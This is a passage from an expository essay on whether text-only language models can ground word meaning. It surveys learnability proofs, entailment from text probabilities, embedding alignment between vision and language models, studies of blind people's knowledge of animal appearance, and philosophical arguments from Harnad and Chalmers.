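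Merrill and colleagues give their learner far more than any text contains. It can ask about any two expressions in any context, and it always gets the right answer. To emulate the meanings of a language, the learner needs two programs. One of them, μ, may ask questions, and turns each expression e into some representation μ(e). The other, δ, may not ask anything. It receives two representations and a context κ, and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value there:

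⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in context κ. The same two programs must work for every language in a class, since the learner isn't told in advance which language it will be given.

The positive result covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is like this, since 2+6 is always 8. The proof gives a procedure for representing each expression by a number. The procedure goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and records the position of the first one that does. The search always ends, because the expression itself is one of the strings. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

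Even this success falls within Putnam's limit. The learner assigns one number to "2+6" and "8" and another to "2+2" and "4", but these numbers are only labels, and nothing in the procedure connects them to quantities of anything.

The negative result concerns languages in which the value of an expression depends on its surroundings, as the meaning of "it" does in English. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programming languages that differ only in the value of a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program defines a function, `leq()`, which checks whether a number n is less than M. The learner must work out, for every n, whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

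Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. M may be infinite, in which case every answer will be yes, or it may be 1,000,001, in which case the answer for the next number is no. Asking about a larger n leaves the same uncertainty, because M could be just above that number too. Since any learner must stop asking at some point, there is always a language that it will get wrong.

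The proof is valid, but it is weak evidence about language models. It holds only if n has no upper limit and the learner is never allowed a mistake. If n cannot exceed a million, a binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities with each question, needs only about 20 questions. Merrill and colleagues mention this. The learner's ignorance of M also has little to do with a lack of grounding, because a programmer who could run the programs but not look up M would see the same answers and be equally unable to work out M.

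Some of the other assumptions make the learner's task too easy, and others make it too hard. The learner gets a correct answer to every question, which no collection of texts provides. The value of an expression also depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in A's messages what "that stick" refers to may depend on what she is looking at. But real text contains many clues besides assertions, and this learner is not allowed to use them. Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code, if anything, but do not claim to have proved anything about English.

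They also consider text by authors who disagree. Suppose one author thinks "Bears can fly" and "Bears can run downhill" are both false, and another thinks only the first is. If an assertion counts whenever at least one author would accept it, then "These two sentences have the same truth value" counts. It would also count if both authors rejected both sentences, so you can't tell from it whether anyone believes that bears can run downhill. Real text is more informative because it also shows how often people say each thing.

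### Entailment from the probabilities of texts

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, if people write in a certain way, entailment can be worked out from the probabilities in a perfect model of what they write.

Their simplest case is a speaker who picks at random from the sentences she believes. Suppose A is equally likely to be in any of three situations:

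- She has a blunt stick, and the only true sentence is "I have a stick."
- She has sharpened the stick, so "I have a spear" is true as well.
- She has the spear and also a rope, so "I have a rope" is a third true sentence.

She sends two sentences, which may be the same. The probability of "spear" followed by "spear" is ⅓ × (0 + ¼ + ⅑), or about 0.12. "Spear" followed by "stick" has the same probability, because the stick sentence is true whenever the spear sentence is. "Stick" followed by "stick" has a probability of 0.45, but "stick" followed by "spear" only 0.12, so having a stick does not entail having a spear. For this speaker, x entails y exactly when the text xy is as probable as the text xx.

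Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes a speaker who tries to be informative and brief, following principles that the philosopher Paul Grice described. For her, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Such a speaker has no reason to add something that already follows from what she has said. After "I have a spear", "I have a stick" is as pointless as saying "I have a stick" twice, and the equation compares the two.

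Counting sentences in a collection of texts would be an impractical way to apply this test. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences this way would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A model that generalizes could need far fewer. In an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations, Merrill and colleagues detected entailment better than chance from a simple model that used only short runs of words. But the formula includes p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice, and there is little reason to expect a language model to estimate that well.

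Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance, but usually in the wrong direction. The theory predicted that sentences entailed by earlier ones would be less likely to come next, but they were more likely. People repeat themselves and explain things. In six collections of text, between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, compared with a few in 100,000 at most for speakers who avoid redundancy. So the models had learned something about entailment, but the theory was wrong about how people write.

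This is good evidence that text carries inferential role, but not that it determines what words refer to. If someone reinterprets every word by Putnam's method, "I have a spear" still entails "I have a stick", because entailment depends only on which sentences are true together. The 2022 paper accordingly says that an ideal model encodes meaning in an inferentialist sense.

### Similar patterns, matched with paired examples

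To work out what words refer to, a learner needs something to match them with, like the list of measurements on the beach. Researchers often use a vision model, a neural network that processes pictures. Language models and vision models both represent each item by an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions, where similar items lie close together. If the words form the same pattern as the pictures, it might be possible to match them by fitting one pattern onto the other.

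In a passage that Ramidi and Scharp quote, Søgaard argues that words people use together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. Someone describing a hike will probably mention mountains, trails and camping, so these words end up near one another in a language model.

He tested this with the language model BERT and the vision model ResNet. Using a few pairs of pictures and words, he found the linear map Ω that brought the picture embeddings A closest to the word embeddings B, so that AΩ ≈ B. He then applied the map to pictures he hadn't used to find it. For 68 percent of them, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059 candidates. Picking 100 words at random would include the right one about once in 800 tries.

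The result is impressive, but it depends on someone matching some of the pictures to words, and nobody does that for O. ResNet had also learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen and labeled, so human concepts had already shaped how it represented pictures.

A 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick suggests that a few links between words and things can be enough for a language model to work out some others. They gave models a few examples that linked a word to a simple stand-in for the world, such as "left" to a position in a grid written out as text. The largest GPT-3 model could then apply some related words that the examples had left out, such as "right", while smaller models struggled. This resembles Michael's story about lavender, and the examples are pairs, like those A gives the octopus on land.

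Kaarina Aho and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp describe, measured more directly how much a few known pairs of words and images help in matching new ones. Their program had to match two unfamiliar words with two unfamiliar images by comparing how each related to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80 percent of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90 percent with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Twenty-one pairs is very few, but choosing between two options is much easier than finding "bear" among tens of thousands of words.

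In another 2022 study, Jack Merullo and colleagues fed the output of vision models into a text-only language model. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear map between the two, on captioned pictures. The language model could then caption new pictures and answer questions about them. A vision model trained without any language conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large, about as well as the others did, but it was worse at conveying which animal it was. So pictures are easy to map onto words partly because words helped to train the other vision models.

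### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that vision models and language models measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways as the models get larger. They propose that such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their theoretical argument, as Ramidi and Scharp explain it, starts with a world made of events. The pointwise mutual information of two events measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

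PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If bears and claws each appear in 1 scene in 100, and appear together in 1 in 1,000, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. If texts and pictures each recorded every event perfectly, with exactly one description and one image per event, both would give the same table of PMI values. Under certain kinds of training, a model's embeddings reproduce that table, so the embeddings of a text model and a picture model would differ only by a rotation.

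Real texts are not like this. People write about dragons, and they don't mention ears every time they see a bear. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the models share some structure, but deny that it reveals reality at its most fundamental. "Dragon" has much the same neighbors in English as in Portuguese, although there are no dragons. They think the models share structure because people made all the texts and pictures, which reflect how people experience the world.

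The likeness is also limited. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that text and image models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), language models align with vision "only partly, and mostly through scale". *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reports that most of the evidence is coarse-grained and that difficulties appear where small differences in meaning matter. The difference between bracing a stick and waving it is small in this sense, but it matters a great deal to A.

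The models in these comparisons can learn separately, without paired pictures and captions. But researchers need those pairs to measure the likeness, since they check whether a picture and its caption have similar neighbors. The hypothesis therefore suggests that a match exists, but doesn't show that a learner could find it without captions.

### Matching without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched the embeddings of two text models without any paired examples. They embedded a million passages with one model and a different million with the other, then trained a translator, vec2vec, to meet three main conditions. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should recover the original. Passages whose embeddings were close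 together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

Translations between models trained only on text landed nearer to the right embedding than to any of 8,191 others for 82 to 100 percent of passages. For one pair of models, the figure fell from 92 to 81 percent when one side had only 50,000 passages, and to 1 percent when it had only 10,000. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs because the method is unstable.

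So a program can fit two large patterns together without help, but both patterns came from text. If O and another octopus had listened to different cables, they might use this method to match their vocabularies, and neither would have learned what a coconut looks like. Results were much more uneven, from 0 to 72 percent, when one of the models was CLIP, which had learned partly from images, and even then every item that vec2vec translated was a piece of text.

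An experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp describe, comes closest to what the octopus would need. It matched images with words without any paired examples, by comparing the distances between images with the distances between words. On a small set of ten categories, the researchers could check all 3,628,800 possible assignments, and the best-fitting one was up to 100 percent correct. A faster method that did not check them all classified 51.1 percent of the pictures correctly in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

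This is the problem of the three objects on the beach, with ten objects and real data, and the result shows that the asymmetries in real data can be enough to match words to things. The result also contradicts Bender and Koller's photograph thought experiment, in which photographs unconnected to the text were supposed to be useless. The task was still much easier than O's would be, because the researchers chose ten words and ten kinds of picture that they knew would match. O would have to work out which of its words name visible things at all. Larger vocabularies may help in one respect, since Brett Roads and Bradley Love found that the correct match stands out more clearly as the number of concepts grows.

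Ramidi and Scharp warn that some of the similarity may come from the methods. Developers train many models with similar objectives, which can give their embeddings similar shapes whatever the data, and common measures can overstate the similarity. Cameras also record the wavelengths that people see, usually from human eye level. An octopus that relied on its own view of the sea floor might have a pattern that did not fit the castaways' words.

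### Whether a mapping that could be found is one the model has

Ramidi and Scharp think that alignment undermines the octopus argument, and they describe how the octopus, O, could learn what "coconut" refers to. It would get a camera, embed the pictures, and try transformations until one fitted the castaways' language. It could then produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the experiments, but Bender and Koller's octopus has no camera, so it has no second pattern to align with the one in the messages.

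A representation counts as a world model only if the system uses it to produce its answers. By the same standard, a language model does not have the mapping from words to things just because the mapping is there implicitly, as the content of a coded message is there before anyone breaks the code. Someone who has only copied out a coded message does not yet understand it, even if it contains everything she would need to break the code. In Merullo's experiment, the language model cannot use a picture at all without a component that the researchers added to map pictures to words.

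The researchers had to add little information, though. Søgaard's map worked for words that were not among its pairs, so much of the information about which picture goes with which word must have come from structure that BERT had learned from text. If the researchers had needed a pair for every word, the map would have been a picture dictionary, and its success would have revealed nothing about the language model.

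Ramidi and Scharp go further and suggest that a model's words are grounded if they have the right patterns of co-occurrence and the world caused those patterns in the right way. The words would then be meaningful before anyone looked for a mapping. But the causal history would explain why the words are meaningful, as it does in accounts of reference by deference, and it would not matter whether the mapping succeeded.

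Harnad's zebra example better shows what the model has and lacks. A reader who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what "zebra" refers to from the description "a horse with stripes". A text-only model has such descriptions for nearly every word, but it has never seen a horse, stripes or anything else they describe.

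## Whether understanding a physical object requires perceiving it

Most people who could advise A have never fought a bear, but they have all picked up sticks, stretched for things just out of reach and stepped out of the way of something heavy. Their knowledge of bears comes from descriptions but rests on what they have learned by perceiving other things, whereas a text-only model has only the descriptions.

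### What people born blind know about animals

People born blind know a good deal about how things look, which they can't have learned by sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, 20 in a laboratory and 35 online. The participants ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height. The blind group and the laboratory group also sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles, by shape, by skin texture and by color.

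To compare these two groups, the researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the counts. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for color, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

The low figure for color is odd, because color was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their color piles in a word or two but gave long, inconsistent descriptions of shapes. If blind people learned mainly from such descriptions, they should have done best on color. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. People can rarely infer color this way, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

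The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of them said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which animal's shape differed most from the others, a wolf, a gorilla or a bear, 70 percent of the sighted group chose the wolf, while 63 percent of the blind group chose the gorilla, which is the least closely related to the other two.

Disagreeing with sighted people is not always a mistake, though. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, which are too fine to see easily. Only the sighted participants reliably ranked bears as larger than cows, but a dairy cow usually weighs more than a grizzly.

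*Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, 2019), a reply to Kim and colleagues, argued that they had been too quick to play down language. Lewis and colleagues used simple programs that learn an embedding for each word by predicting which words appear around it. Although these programs have no separate machinery for inference, the similarities they found between animals' names correlated with blind and sighted people's judgments of shape, texture and color. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare", an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.90 between blind and sighted people's judgments. The programs' results correlated at 0.63 with the blind group's judgments and 0.59 with the sighted group's.

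The programs also captured color much less well than shape. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) offered a reason. In 750 million words of subtitles, only 25 percent of the colors people gave animals were the typical ones. For 23 of the 30 animals, the color mentioned most often was not the typical one; for elephants, it was white. People seldom mention what their listeners already know, so blind people may be learning from descriptions after all, but the descriptions may be misleading.

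Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the program on every dimension. The program also made mistakes that no person makes, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. They had never denied that language matters, but they thought it mostly tells blind people what kind of animal something is, and that blind people infer its appearance from that. But as Ostarek and colleagues point out, blind people presumably learn about kinds from language too, so learning from descriptions is hard to separate from inferring from kinds.

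A blind person still differs from a text-only model because she has felt fur and feathers, carried heavy bags and heard dogs run towards her. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because she already knows other shapes by touch, but could not learn its color. If he was right, a learner without touch should learn shape no better than color. Lewis and colleagues' programs had no sense of touch and still did better on shape than on color, so touch cannot be the whole explanation.

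Touch may matter more for understanding sticks than for understanding bears. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people, when asked to convey words by silent gestures, gestured less often than sighted people for animals but equally often for objects that people handle. If A's correspondent were blind, he would know bears mainly through language, but unlike a text-only model he would have held sticks.

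### Sensory knowledge in language models

Several studies have measured how much sensory knowledge language models have. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that models trained only on text recover part of the structure of human color perception, in which red is closer to orange than to green. They thought the models were unlikely to match that structure completely, because people don't use color words only to report what they see.

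In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge how similar pairs of colors, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres were. The answers correlated with people's in all six areas and reproduced the color wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. The researchers call this a lower bound on how much one can learn about perception from language. That is reasonable for GPT-3, which learned only from text, but GPT-4 may have learned some of it from images. Textbooks also explain that octaves sound alike, so the models may not have had to infer it from indirect clues.

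Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison, covering about 4,442 words, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They gave four models the same rating tasks that thousands of people had done. Some ratings concerned emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others concerned how much people experience a thing, such as a flower, through each of six senses, including smell, or through actions of five parts of the body, including the torso.

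The researchers then tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as another person's did. This table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

| Model | Learned from | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
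| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Despite the zeros, the text-only models may have learned something about the senses. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the median correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's was 0.35 on the sensory and bodily scales, compared with 0.64 on the others.

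The scales most closely related to vision improved most between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the visual scale itself, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Training on images may have contributed to GPT-4's lead, but according to the earlier version, OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differ. Gemini also learned from images and matched people on none of the sensory scales, so images alone don't explain GPT-4's success.

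Researchers do not agree on whether GPT-4 counts as a text-only model. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, describe the version they tested as trained exclusively on text. But a version that accepts only text may still have learned from images, so its results are not reliable evidence about Bender and Koller's thesis. In the 2025 study, 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 estimated how many colors objects such as fairy tale books and instruction manuals have. On average, individual sighted people's answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's answers correlated at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 on average with those of both blind and sighted people.

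A model that scores poorly on sensory ratings may also be able to improve without eyes or hands. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of other words. The added training data were only numbers that people wrote down, so either the model already had much of the relevant information or a modest amount of human guidance supplied it.

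Researchers have also compared models with people on tasks other than rating. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports experiments in which 21 models listed the properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier studies. The models' answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. But the paper also reports evidence that Google's Gemma models have internal features related to the senses, bodily and emotional states, and social life. A model may therefore hold information of this kind without using it as people do when they describe a concept.

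### "Heavy", "sharp" and "within reach"

People learn what "heavy" and "sharp" mean largely with their hands, and they judge whether something is within reach by how far they can stretch. If the pattern Xu and colleagues found also held for advice, text-only models should do worst with these words.

A result about word ratings may not carry over to knowledge of objects, because a rating measures how strongly people connect a word with a sense or a part of the body. A model could wrongly estimate how much people associate "log" with their arms and still have learned that a wet log is too heavy to swing. Text contains a lot of information about weight, such as shipping weights and remarks that a sofa took three people to carry. But people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that an elephant is gray or that they could lift a broom. A text-only model should therefore be better at ranking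 a log, a broom and a pencil by weight than at telling whether one of two similar branches is too heavy for A to hold level.

People tend to mention sharpness when it matters, such as when someone gets cut, so "sharp" should be easier to learn from text than "heavy". It is harder to learn how sharp a broken branch must be to get through a bear's fur and skin. Few of the people who could advise A have felt how much a bear's hide resists a point either, so they would have to rely on what others have written.

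"Within reach" is different because whether something is within reach can change from moment to moment. If A writes that the bear is three metres away and her stick is two metres long, her correspondent can work out whether she can reach it from those numbers and the length of her arm. If she writes only that the bear is getting close, he needs a sense of how frightened people use "close". Having arms of his own would help him only a little, because the answer depends on the length of hers.

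### How many words one must learn directly

Harnad argued that a system must learn some words through its senses before it can learn others from definitions. He and his colleagues have since tried to measure how many it needs. They treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow to each word from every word in its definition. Here is a tiny dictionary with six words:

| Word | Words used to define it |
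|---|---|
| spear | stick, sharp |
| stick | wood |
| wood | tree |
| tree | wood |
| sharp | cut |
| cut | sharp |

No definition uses "spear", so nobody needs it to learn any other word, and we can remove it. We can then remove "stick" for the same reason. Of the four words left, "tree" and "wood" define each other, and so do "sharp" and "cut". A reader who knows none of these four can't learn them from their definitions. But if she learns "tree" and "sharp" directly, she can get "wood" from "tree" and "cut" from "sharp", then "stick", and finally "spear". Learning either word from each pair directly would be enough.

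*Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) found that removing words in this way reduces a real dictionary to about 10 percent of its words. Finding the smallest set of words that breaks every loop is much harder for a computer. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) puts the size of that set at about 1 percent of the dictionary, which would be about 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000.

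By this estimate, what Bender called a toehold could be as small as 500 words learned directly. Several different sets of words would be enough, so a particular person's set need not include "bear", which fits the fact that most people learn about bears secondhand. But 500 is a minimum in principle. Definitions leave things out, so someone who knew only 500 words directly would probably misidentify many of the things she had read about.

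A text-only model has learned none of the 500 words through the senses. In *Language writ large* (2025), a paper in the form of a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad says that language models completely lack this sensory grounding, which he thinks connects words to their referents. The dictionary studies show that a learner cannot start from definitions alone, but they do not prove that grounding has to come from the senses. A language model learns from billions of sentences in which people use "sharp" and "cut". These carry much more information than two circular definitions, though they do not put the model in contact with anything sharp. Harnad's argument is therefore better at explaining how a learner could identify what words refer to than at showing a limit on what it could infer about spears.

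### Thinkers without senses

Harnad's position is one version of an old claim that thinking depends on sensing. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the general claim. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything, including its own body.

The idea has a distant precursor in the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully formed, suspended in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses even though he isn't using them.

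Chalmers thinks that no human being has ever been a pure thinker, and that a person born without any working senses would very probably never develop thought. He therefore considers other possible beings, such as a computer that wakes up with no senses and starts to think about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His argument goes roughly like this:

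1. We can coherently conceive of such a being.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. Nobody has found a convincing reason to think otherwise in this case.
4. So thinking does not require the ability to sense.

Much of Chalmers's paper defends the third step. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that sensory experience or imagery is part of every concept. Chalmers replies that this is plausible for "red" but not for "two", and that even if it were true of people, it would not follow that it is true of other thinkers. He similarly replies to externalism that thinking about water may require some connection with water, but it doesn't follow that thinking about the number two requires a connection with anything.

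Someone might also say that thinking has a hidden nature, much as water turned out to be H₂O, and that this nature involves the senses. The computer would then only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He answers that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks. This is persuasive if the machine can prove theorems and draw conclusions from them, since it is unclear what we would lose by calling that thought.

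The second step is more doubtful, because we can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Even if the whole argument works, it doesn't show that a being without senses could understand physical objects such as bears. A being that can think about prime numbers without senses might still be unable to think about sticks. Chalmers accepts that there are significant limits on what anyone could think without senses. He also says he is only rebutting one argument that language models cannot think or understand, not arguing that they do.

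### What a body might add

People who think that understanding depends on the body can therefore accept that arithmetic can be understood without one and still make a good case about sticks. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025), theories of grounded cognition hold that concepts get their meaning from systems such as those for perception and movement. A person's body shapes her concepts, for instance through her handedness, and so do regularities in her surroundings, such as the constant downward pull of gravity. On this view, much of what people understand by "heavy" is what lifting has taught them to expect, rather than a point on a scale of kilograms.

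Suppose a correspondent who has held sticks reads A's message. He may imagine himself bracing the long stick against the cliff, notice that his wet hands would slip, and tell her to wrap it in her sleeve. Nobody has written about this cliff, and he tests the plan using his memory of holding things rather than a list of facts about friction. A text-only model has no such memory, and people may never have written down much of what his contains.

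This argument is better than the claim that every concept is sensory, because it identifies something perception contributes to the answer. But the correspondent can only tell A in words what they learn by imagining the scene, and a model might produce the same words by combining things it has read, such as that wet wood is slippery and that cloth improves a grip. The argument therefore supports predicting that text-only models will miss practical details that people notice by imagining the action. It does not show that a model would still fail to understand the stick if it reliably supplied such details.

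Chalmers thinks the evidence favors a weaker embodied view, on which the body contributes to some thoughts but not all. In people, the body probably contributes to the concept of a stick. Studies of people alone cannot settle whether the body must contribute to that concept in every possible thinker.

### Understanding without experience

Knowing what it is like to see a bear would not help A's correspondent much, because A can see the bear herself. If the species matters, he can ask whether it has a shoulder hump, and he needs only to have read that a hump suggests a brown bear. He also needs to know how fast the bear runs, how far it can reach and what a stick will do when something heavy hits it, and none of these facts is about how bears or sticks look or feel to anyone.

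He could still lack something that matters in other ways. A person who has never seen color may know that polar bears are white without knowing what white looks like. If understanding "bear" requires knowing what it is like to meet one, a text-only model probably doesn't understand the word, but neither do most people who could save A's life.

Evidence that a system understands bears is also not, by itself, evidence that it is conscious. Good advice or a working internal model of the scene would be evidence of consciousness only if a conscious system were more likely to produce them than an unconscious one. We have no independent reason to think so, because we can explain both by what the system learned and how it uses it, without mentioning experience. Someone who thinks that any system that processes information in a certain way has experiences could argue from the system's internal workings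 to consciousness, but the conclusion would depend on that theory. Others hold that nothing unconscious can really understand, so they would have to show that the system was conscious before calling its good advice understanding.

Chalmers likewise separates whether a pure thinker thinks from whether thinking feels like anything to it. Even sensing can occur without experience, since people can perceive things unconsciously.

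Asking the model would not settle the matter either. When Hauptman and colleagues asked participants to explain their estimates, a sighted person said that in her experience instruction manuals were usually not very colorful. GPT-4 wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". Its training may have included pictures of manuals, but it also learned from many people who write "I've seen" when they give their reasons, so it would probably have used the phrase even if it had never seen anything.
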